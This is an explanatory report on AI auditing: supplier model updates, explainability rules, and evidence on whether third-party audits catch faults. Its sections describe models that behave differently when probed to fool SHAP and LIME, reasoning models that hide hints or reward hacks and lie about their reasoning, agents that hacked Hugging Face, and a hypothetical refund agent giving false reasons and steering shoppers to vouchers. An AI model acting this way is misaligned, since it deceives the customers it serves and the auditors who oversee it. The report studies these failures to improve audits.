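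Deciding whether a system has changed enough to need a new assessment requires an earlier assessment as a baseline. CERRE notes that general-purpose AI systems usually have no initial conformity assessment that defines their purpose. If the developer of a general office assistant gradually gives it tools and the ability to plan, there is no assessed version to compare it with.

### Changes that the certified firm never sees

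The retailer rents its model, so the supplier can change how the agent behaves without altering anything the retailer controls. According to Lab Manager's *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs*, any update to a model's weights (the numbers set during training) in effect creates a new model, even if the version number stays the same. The retailer can't approve or test an update it doesn't know about.

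Suppliers give notice of some changes. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI gives customers six months or more for models in general release, but sometimes only two weeks for previews. Under these promises, customers learn when a version will be retired, but not whether a version still in service has started to behave differently. Two weeks is also short compared with AIUC-1's cycle of outside tests, so the retailer could run on a replacement model for more than two months before the testers return.

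The rules do little to close this gap. AIUC-1 requires checks on model suppliers that cover data handling, personal information, security and compliance, but the text on those checks doesn't mention notice of changes. CERRE finds the AI Act largely silent on how companies in a supply chain should tell one another about modifications. The Act does require a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The retailer could ask its model supplier for a similar contract that also requires advance notice of any update, although a small customer may not get one.

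Without such a contract, the retailer can choose a dated model version where the supplier offers one, and run the same few hundred test cases every day to look for sudden shifts in the results. An auditor can check that it does both. But if the specification doesn't require the retailer to look for supplier changes, the auditor can't record a nonconformity when the retailer fails to do so.

A certified system can also be affected by changes to another system that its owner neither buys nor controls. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system within its approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something different from those used in the second system's validation tests, so its alarms may get worse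 even though nobody has changed it. Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification, so the rules may not require anyone to assess the two systems together.

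## What do audit schemes require on explainability, and can an auditor check it?

Even with a complete record of every change to its refund agent, the retailer may not know why the agent refused a particular refund. Laws and audit schemes deal with this under the heading of explainability, but they use the word for at least four things:

- documents about the system, such as a file recording the refund agent's model, data sources and test results;
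- instructions for its operator, such as a guide that tells returns staff how often the agent errs and when to overrule it;
- reasons for the person affected, such as a message telling a shopper why the agent won't refund their trainers;
- an account of what inside the model produced the output.

The retailer could keep an excellent file on the agent while the agent sends shoppers reasons that had nothing to do with its decisions.

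### Documents and instructions

ISO/IEC 42001 mostly concerns documents and instructions. NIST, the US standards agency, compares the standard with its own framework and lists the relevant items, including technical documentation, information for users, and information for other interested parties. According to Cyberday's *A.8.2*, a software vendor's paraphrase of the control on users, the organisation decides what information its users need and must provide it in an accessible form. For other interested parties, AvISO's *Information for interested parties* explains that the organisation works out what it is obliged to report, which might include test records, risks or logs.

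IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* calls the standard "light on detail". As with the retailer's own risk criteria, an auditor can check that the retailer decided what its returns staff need to know, but can hardly object if the retailer didn't include the reasons for individual refusals.

The EU AI Act is more specific about high-risk systems such as hiring tools. The European Commission's *Article 13*, a page with the current legal text, lists what the instructions for deployers (the organisations that use a system) must contain, including the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and human oversight measures. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The maker of a hiring tool that produces only a score could argue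 that the tool has no such ability. It would still have to make the tool transparent enough for recruiters to interpret the score and use it appropriately, because that duty is not limited to "where applicable".

Instructions under Article 13 must be correct as well as clear, so an assessor can compare them with evidence. If the maker's instructions give an accuracy of 94%, the assessor can rerun the test. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns the Act's transparency duties into a list of checks. An assessor can do several of them just by reading, such as checking whether a model card (a standard summary of a model) is available and whether the text explains technical terms in plain language. It is much harder to judge whether individual outputs have understandable explanations produced with a recognised method, which is another check on the list.

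### Reasons for the person affected

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. It covers systems on the Act's list of stand-alone uses, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant, for example, could demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The employer must answer even if neither it nor the company that sold it the tool can explain individual scores.

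It is unclear when this right begins. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the 2026 amendments postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 13 and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Under the amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, provisions without their own start date apply from 2 August 2026. On that reading the applicant already has the right, but an employer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027.

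Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes "other EU law" to mean mainly the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the GDPR right in a case about an Austrian phone company that had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied*. It added that telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, which an auditor can test.

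IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, is closer to a checklist. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which grades transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users of a robot, level 1 requires a manual, and level 3 requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?" For accident investigators, level 4 requires a log of the reasons for the robot's main decisions. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* confirms that the final standard kept five levels for each group. Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot could comply by having an adequate user manual.

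The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest and relevant to the causes of an action. But the assessor only tests whether the required property is demonstrably present. A refund agent with a "why?" button passes that part easily. Establishing whether its answers are honest takes much more work, and the draft doesn't specify how to do it.

### Rationale or justification?

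*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability* (ISO/IEC TS 6254, 2025) gives guidance on explainability methods and lists AI auditors among the people who may need explanations. It defines explainability as a property that enables a given audience to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour.

In a March 2025 draft, ISO/IEC distinguished two meanings of "reasons": a *rationale*, which identifies what affected the decision, and a *justification*, which gives information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not that information affected the system. Either counts as an explanation in the draft. For example, if a shopper returned trainers after the 30-day deadline, "you missed the deadline" justifies a refusal even if the agent refused because the shopper had made nine other returns that year.

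Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if the factors it cites are the ones that produced the output. A requirement to "provide an explanation" doesn't specify whether the explanation must be faithful.

### The SAIA scheme

Forster, Schilling and colleagues, in *AI Assessment in Practice*, describe how they worked with CertX, a Swiss certification body, and derived the SAIA scheme's objectives from 38 standards, laws and guidance documents. Because such documents rarely name a method for testing a model, the team also evaluated 95 technical methods and linked selected ones to the objectives. (The paper gives 95 as the total for transparency, reliability, safety and security together, but elsewhere as the number for reliability alone.)

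Each objective has one or more "means of compliance", which can be a process, a document or a technical method. Transparency has 29 objectives and 53 means of compliance. One objective asks the applicant to identify and document methods that meet the system's explainability needs. Its means of compliance depend on the model:

- for a decision tree, list the branches that led to the output;
- for a linear regression, name the inputs with the most weight;
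- for other models whose workings are open to inspection, apply an interpretability method.

A decision tree's branches are its decision process, so they explain its decisions faithfully, and an auditor can follow them by hand. A linear regression is nearly as easy to follow. Neither helps much in auditing a refund agent built on a language model with billions of weights.

Beyond checking for a document, the scheme calls for statistical tests and human reviewers to evaluate the explanation methods, and for an assessment of how stable the explanations are relative to the model's outputs. Forster and colleagues tried their workflow on two computer vision systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. They left requirements for language models to later work because those models' behaviour depends on context and is sometimes unpredictable. They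 also warn that programmers developed the available toolboxes largely without reference to regulation, so it is unclear how well the toolboxes suit compliance checks.

### How SHAP scores inputs

Several of those toolboxes include feature attribution, which estimates how much each input pushed an output up or down. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced one well-known method, SHAP, in 2017. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together.

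Suppose the retailer has a small model that gives each return a fraud score from 0 to 100, based on the shopper's number of past returns and their postcode. One shopper scores 70. SHAP would explain the score like this:

1. Take a background sample of other shoppers and average their scores. The average is 20.
2. Give everyone in the sample this shopper's number of returns but leave their own postcodes. The average rises to 40.
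3. Instead, give everyone this shopper's postcode but leave their own returns. The average is 30.
4. Give everyone both, which produces the shopper's actual score of 70.
5. Work out what each input adds in each possible order. If returns come first they add 20, and the postcode then adds 30. If the postcode comes first it adds 10, and returns then add 40.
6. Average over the orders. Returns get 30 points and the postcode gets 20, which together make up the gap between 20 and 70.

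For *n* inputs, the score of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, and *v(S)* is the average output when only the inputs in *S* are fixed at this shopper's values. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the result from a sample or uses a shortcut for particular kinds of model.

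SHAP scores depend on the background sample. If everyone in it came from the shopper's own postcode, the postcode would score zero, however much the model relied on it. SHAP also runs the model on artificial shoppers, some with nearly impossible combinations of features, such as 40 past returns on an account opened yesterday.

### How to make a biased model look harmless

Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues exploited those artificial cases in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, published in 2020. (LIME is a related method that makes many small changes to one case and fits a simple model to the results.) They trained a detector to tell real cases from artificial ones. Their system used a biased rule for real cases but switched to a harmless rule when the detector recognised an artificial one, so the explanation method mostly measured the harmless rule. In one experiment with data from the COMPAS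 investigation, race alone decided the predictions for real defendants, but the explanations pointed largely to irrelevant inputs that the researchers had added. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

Zachariah Carmichael and Walter Scheirer later developed a defence that checks whether a model treats ordinary and artificial cases inconsistently. But in 2023, *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, by Gabriel Laberge and colleagues, described an attack that does not change the model. The audited company instead picks a misleading background sample that still looks representative. The attack reduced the apparent importance of a sensitive input by up to 90%.

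These are laboratory demonstrations, so they don't show how often companies cheat. But they are a reason for the auditor to draw the background sample from the full records rather than accept one from the client, and to test the live system rather than a copy the client has prepared. A specification that only requires "SHAP explanations for each decision" doesn't require the auditor to do either.

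### Does a language model's stated reasoning reflect what drove its answer?

Like many language models, the refund agent can write out its reasoning before it answers. This text is easier to read than a list of scores, but it may not accurately record how the agent made its decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in about 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%. The researchers also trained models in six settings where a scoring flaw let them earn rewards with wrong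 answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the settings their reasoning mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without planting hints. They asked pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, which suggests that something other than the argument determined the answer. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

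The same Claude model looks poor on one test and excellent on the other because the tests measure different things. The hint experiment counts only cases in which the hint changed the answer, whereas the paired-question test counts contradictions among all pairs. A model can be consistent without disclosing what influenced it. In August 2025, METR also found that when it made the hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing, the reasoning almost always revealed their use.

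William Walden's 2026 paper, *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, extends the hint experiment by instructing models to report anything unusual in the prompt. Models still denied relying on hints that demonstrably changed their answers, even when the instructions allowed them to use hints.

The 2025 models are well out of date, so those percentages aren't a reliable guide to the retailer's agent. But an agent could act on a simple fact like "the customer has made nine returns" without working through it in writing, which makes that fact more like a hint about a professor than one of METR's puzzles.

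### Checking the refund agent's reasons

An auditor can run a similar experiment. Suppose the agent refuses to refund some trainers and tells the shopper that they missed the 30-day deadline. The shopper returned them after 34 days and has made nine other returns this year. The auditor copies the case into a test environment, where the agent can't pay out real money, and makes four versions. In two, the return comes after 20 days instead of 34. In two, the shopper has made one other return instead of nine. Because the agent doesn't always give the same answer, the auditor runs each version 50 times. The results might look like this:

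| | Nine other returns | One other return |
|---|---|---|
| Returned after 34 days | 48 of 50 refused | 6 of 50 refused |
| Returned after 20 days | 45 of 50 refused | 3 of 50 refused |

Changing the factor the agent cited makes almost no difference to the decision, but changing the shopper's number of returns, which the agent never mentioned, reverses it. The stated reason was unfaithful, and the agent was also breaking the returns policy, since it usually paid late claims from shoppers who rarely returned anything.

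The auditor needs all four versions. Suppose the agent had instead nearly always refused, except in the version with 20 days and one other return. Changing only the deadline would then have made no difference, and an auditor who stopped there would have called the explanation false. But either factor would have been enough for a refusal, so the stated reason would have been true but incomplete.

The auditor also has to change the facts consistently. If the order record shows 20 days but the courier's message still shows 34, the agent may react to the contradiction. One case proves little about the agent in general, so the auditor would repeat the test on perhaps a hundred randomly chosen refusals. The test can miss a factor that nobody thinks to vary, such as the shopper's spelling.

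None of these requirements prescribes this test, but a scheme could easily add one that does. For example, it could require that in at least 90% of sampled refusals, correcting the cited problem leads to a refund unless the agent has cited another valid obstacle. ISO/IEC's draft already has a term for a similar property, "behavioural accuracy", meaning how closely the outcomes that follow from an explanation match the system's actual decisions.

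### What an auditor can verify

An auditor can verify documents and instructions fairly well, because their statements can be compared with settings, logs and test results. The auditor can only partly test the reasons given to the person affected, by checking whether the cited factors affect the outcome. The auditor cannot establish that the agent has disclosed every factor that does.

An auditor mostly can't get an account of what happened inside the model. In 2025 Anthropic's interpretability researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the answer roughly while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also requires access to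 the model's internal workings, which the retailer's auditor won't have if the supplier hosts the model and shares only its outputs.

Some people would reply that an explanation's usefulness matters more than any of this. The European consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must let consumers effectively challenge decisions. With a clear justification, a shopper can check a decision against the published policy without knowing about pathways in a neural network. Human clerks also give tidy reasons after they have made a decision.

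This is a good argument against demanding an account of the model's internals for every refund, but not against testing whether the stated reasons are faithful. If the agent blames the deadline, the shopper may spend an evening finding proof that they posted the trainers on day 20, only for the agent to refuse again because of the nine returns. The explanation is clear, but it doesn't help the shopper challenge the decision because it is unfaithful. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) proposes making correctness part of the definition of explainability, which would at least give an auditor grounds for a nonconformity. A convincing but wrong explanation can also do harm that giving no explanation would not. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model, and returns staff who trust the agent's reasons are less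 likely to overrule it.

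## Do third-party audits find the faults they are meant to find?

An auditor who ran the four-version test on the refund agent would catch many false explanations. It is harder to learn whether auditors usually catch the faults they should, because a clean report can mean either a sound system or a careless audit. The most useful evidence comes from cases in which a second party independently examined the same thing. Few of these cases involve AI, and the most rigorous one from any field concerns factory pollution in India.

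### What New York City's bias audits compute

Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to automated tools that employers use to choose people for jobs and promotions in New York City. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an independent auditor must check the tool for bias every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

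The audit is mostly arithmetic. Suppose the retailer's hiring tool selects 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its *impact ratio*, which is 1 for men and 0.8 for women. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of race and sex.

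US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that Local Law 144 has no pass mark. The retailer would still comply with a ratio of 0.3, provided it published the figure. The required calculations also leave out age and disability.

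### How many employers publish an audit?

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found 18 (under 5%) that had posted an audit report and 13 that had posted a notice for applicants.

The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, weighs it above every other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. If the retailer's recruiters look at the score alongside the CV, the retailer can decide that the law doesn't apply, and an outsider has no way to check.

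This discretion may also bias the published results toward good ratios. An employer that sees a poor ratio has an obvious reason to conclude that the law does not cover its tool after all. Nobody has measured how often that happens.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 by 11 auditors. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. So the audits do find disparities, which the law's critics sometimes overlook. But many of the figures are unreliable and can overstate or understate the disparities.

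Missing data is the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 50 people applied to the retailer without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate was really 40 out of 150, and their impact ratio against the men's 0.5 falls from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool selected all 50, the ratio rises to 1.2. In general, if the tool selected *s* of *a* known applicants in a group and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere between

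s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x).

Where auditors disclosed how many applicants were unknown, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this extreme assumption. The figure was 28% when Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

Some audits didn't use data from real applicants. The law allows "test data" when there is too little historical data, and 16% of the audit reports used it. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores tend to make every group look equal, whatever the tool does. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so the retailer could post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

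The audits also contained plain mistakes. In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the law requires. Some selection rates didn't match the applicant numbers in the same table. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

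### The Comptroller's second look

The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's work up to June 2025. City staff had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same set and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper.

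Those 17 are potential violations, and one company may account for several. They concern the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how employers posted the results. Timko and Schmidt of DCI, a firm that sells these bias audits, give this breakdown in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They add that the 32 names came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit. Neither review could therefore show much about employers that had published nothing, which may be the larger problem.

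The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The hotline advised one test caller to take the complaint to the employer.

In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to consult the city's technology office and to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints, to study why it receives so few complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. Without those steps, the department's lack of evidence offers little reassurance that non-compliance is not widespread.

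In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still listed the Comptroller's review among three developments employers should know about. Another was an Illinois law, in force since January, that prohibits discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions. An employer can break the Illinois law if its tool discriminates against applicants, whereas Local Law 144 penalises only missing audits and notices.

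### A randomised experiment on auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had been required since 1996 to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent the readings to the regulator.

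The formal rules of this system were fairly strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants typically paid less for an audit than it cost to take and analyse the readings, so some auditors were presumably not taking them all.

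The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants into a reformed scheme for two years.

| | Ordinary plants | Plants in the reformed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Did anyone recheck the readings? | Only for the researchers' comparison, at the end | Yes, 20% of them, on unannounced visits |
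| Did pay depend on accuracy? | No | In the second year, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

Engineering colleges rechecked the readings, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, by measuring the same pollutants at the same places. At ordinary plants, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. The invented readings were usually just below the limit, presumably because auditors expected them to attract little attention.

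The reforms reduced false passes by 80%, to roughly 6%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more honestly in the reformed one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the firms' character. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

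Because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, they can't say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants chose their own auditors, for instance, auditors known to be lenient would still attract business despite the rechecks. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept money from the plant.

### How much of this carries over to AI?

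Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. The same conflict of interest exists in AI auditing, since AI companies also usually choose and pay their auditors. Whether the remedy would work there is less clear, because it depended on being able to measure the same thing twice.

Some AI audits can be checked by repeating part of them. If an auditor reports the results of 1,000 test refunds, a second team could repeat 200 of them on the same version of the agent. The results wouldn't match exactly, because the agent's behaviour varies, but a large gap in the error rates would expose invented or careless results. The second team would have to run its tests before the supplier updated the model.

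A judgement such as "the retailer's oversight of its AI is adequate" is much harder to recheck, because two auditors who disagree about it have no instrument reading to settle the matter. Auditors paid more for agreeing with the second team might even learn to give safe, conventional answers.

Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off, whereas a shoe retailer that receives a critical report on a voluntary certificate can usually decline to publish it. The experiment is strong evidence that certified auditors can be badly wrong when clients choose and pay them, and good evidence that a regulator can fix this where a second measurement is possible. It is much weaker evidence about how to fix an audit of governance.

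### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The largest online platforms and search engines must hire an independent auditor at least once a year (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025). The auditor checks whether they meet their duties, which include assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as harm to public debate or public health. Some of these risks come from the algorithms that decide what users see. The first 19 providers published their audit reports at the end of 2024.

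Three large accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) did 17 of those 19 audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). There was no settled benchmark for a good risk assessment, so most auditors checked whether the platform had documented a process. A platform must assess the risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for example, recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but avoided saying whether any particular feature should have had an assessment.

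X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give negative opinions on the systemic risk duties. It found basic gaps in how X had assessed its recommendation algorithms, content moderation and advertising. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but couldn't produce it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, and the next year it hired BDO instead.

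BDO gave no conclusion on the duties that the European Commission was investigating at X, following guidance from an accounting industry group it belongs to. The group reasons that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. That is true, but it leaves auditors giving no conclusion where there is most reason for doubt. X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and some EU audit rules require companies to do so from time to time. Whatever the reason, the change left the public with no opinion on these duties, where it had previously had a critical one.

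Albert notes that in November 2025 the UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X.

KPMG (2026), which sells these audits, reports steady improvement. Positive opinions rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The rest were positive with comments. These three categories add up to 100% in both rounds, so KPMG appears to have left out withheld opinions. If so, the negative share falls whenever an auditor withholds an opinion instead of giving a negative one, even if the platform has fixed nothing. KPMG says that the Commission's investigations limit the overall conclusions.

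### A trial of an AI assurance method

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* comes closer to testing audits of AI in general. Its assessors interview everyone from senior managers to users, collect data, code and documents, and grade each stage of the project on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The researchers tried this on a company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed 11 people.

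The audits found faults that no accuracy test would have revealed. The company's leaders had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to be seen doing something with AI, and nobody had properly consulted its intended users. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected the people it was supposed to help, but had no way to find out.

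This doesn't give a detection rate, though. The company had already scrapped the tagging tool, so its staff had the benefit of hindsight. The researchers applied their own method and had no independent list of faults to compare with their findings. They also collected no data or performance results from either system, so the part of the method that examines outcomes went largely untested. Six outside experts expected the method to be useful, but had seen only a ten-minute presentation of it.

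The researchers call their evidence exploratory and say a real test of effectiveness would be a randomised study that follows organisations over time. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance, helped fund the work.

### The client chooses and pays

An auditor can please a client by choosing among reasonable interpretations. For example, the retailer's two unapproved refunds could reasonably count as either a minor or a major nonconformity, and an auditor who wants to keep the retailer as a client has a financial reason to choose minor.

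Where audits are voluntary, the client can also choose not to be audited. One expert in the assurance trial, a lawyer at a large car company, couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third-party assessment. If most companies feel that way, a strict auditor risks losing clients who decide against an audit as well as those who switch to a more lenient auditor.

### Auditors often can't see enough

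An outside investigation of OpenAI in summer 2026 shows how much even an unpaid assessor can depend on the company it assesses. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined what had happened. Their investigation was open-ended, with no specification to check against, but an auditor would have faced the same obstacles.

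OpenAI set the dates the team could investigate. OpenAI's own inquiry and its plans for preventing a repeat were out of scope. The company could also remove any non-public information from the report, except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

The team worked at OpenAI's offices for six days instead of the planned two. It started with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity that OpenAI had selected. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, which partly overlapped with the first. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but the investigators couldn't have collected the transcripts themselves.

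Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in the time available, so the team had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the team sometimes took a while to notice, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied.

METR took no fee but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript, excluding salaries. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) observed that OpenAI was the subject of the investigation, supplied the analysis tool and funded its use. To avoid this, an investigator would have had to find other funding and, ideally, use another company's model.

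METR worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It says this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. A company that controls access can therefore influence an assessor without paying a fee. METR now wants outside experts to have broad access after serious incidents, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

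### Too few people have the skills

The New York audits show that auditors and reviewers can lack even basic skills. The main calculation in these audits is a division, yet over half of them contain an invalid ratio. The city's reviewers could have asked its technology office for help but mostly didn't, and they missed problems that the Comptroller's staff later found in the same documents. Auditing an agent built on a language model is much harder than calculating these ratios or reviewing the audits.

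Few people know both AI and auditing. Desai, whose firm sells accredited AI audits, warns that expertise in one doesn't automatically qualify someone to assess every aspect of a system. Some experts in the assurance trial expected errors because assessors would differ in skill and judgement, and one thought the errors could be quite severe for a high-risk system.

A shortage of auditors also makes the conflict of interest harder to regulate. If only a few firms can audit a frontier developer, a regulator will hesitate to disqualify one.

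### What would help, and what it would cost

Accreditation is the usual answer to the skills problem, and California's plan to designate auditors is a version of it. Desai also wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of assessors' work, but accepts that assurance could become too expensive for smaller developers. Gujarat's auditors were already certified when they passed plants that broke the pollution limits, so accreditation is unlikely to be enough if the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

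Disclosure is cheaper. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers file every audit with the regulator in a standard, machine-readable format, and that the regulator keep them all on one public page. Their team of six spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the New York audits, partly because employers sometimes replaced old reports with new ones. Public reports also let outsiders catch bad work. Researchers could spot the random scores, and Albert could compare X's two auditors, only because the law required publication. But disclosure is bad for companies with poor results, so it works badly when they can decide for themselves whether the duty applies.

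Assigning auditors, rather than letting companies choose them, is the reform with the best evidence and would change current practice the most. New York City, the Digital Services Act, Illinois and the White House accord all let the company pick its auditor. In Gujarat the assigned auditors received almost twice the usual fee, and the rechecks cost extra. Purely random assignment could send a specialist in medical imaging to audit an AI agent that handles refunds, so an AI scheme would have to assign auditors from a list of people qualified for the type of system. Developers would object to showing their secrets to an auditor they hadn't chosen, and perhaps also to a second team doing rechecks. A legal duty of confidentiality would partly address that objection, but each additional person with access adds some risk of a leak.

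Public bodies can avoid both the fee and the problem of access. The EU set up a panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026. According to The Next Web, the panel can trigger the Commission's powers to investigate a general-purpose model by issuing an alert, and a third of its members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. Taxpayers would have to fund any regular testing, and governments would compete with AI companies for staff. New York City's department, also a public body, found one problem where there may have been 17. A second public body was able to identify the 17 possible problems because it had the authority to check the department's work.

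## Why can a system meet its specification and still behave badly?

Better pay, access and training would help auditors catch more of the faults that their specifications cover, but not the faults that they leave out. Even if a skilled, independent auditor checks the refund agent against every requirement and judges each one correctly, the agent could still treat customers badly without anyone having changed it since the audit.

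### The inference that a certificate invites

A customer who sees the certificate is likely to reason like this:

1. The specification lists what the agent has to do.
2. The agent did all of it on the inputs that the auditor tested.
3. So the agent is acceptable in use.

The list of requirements may omit something important. Suppose the agent talks people with faulty shoes into accepting a voucher when the retailer owes them cash. If no requirement mentions vouchers, the agent can do this every time and still pass the audit.

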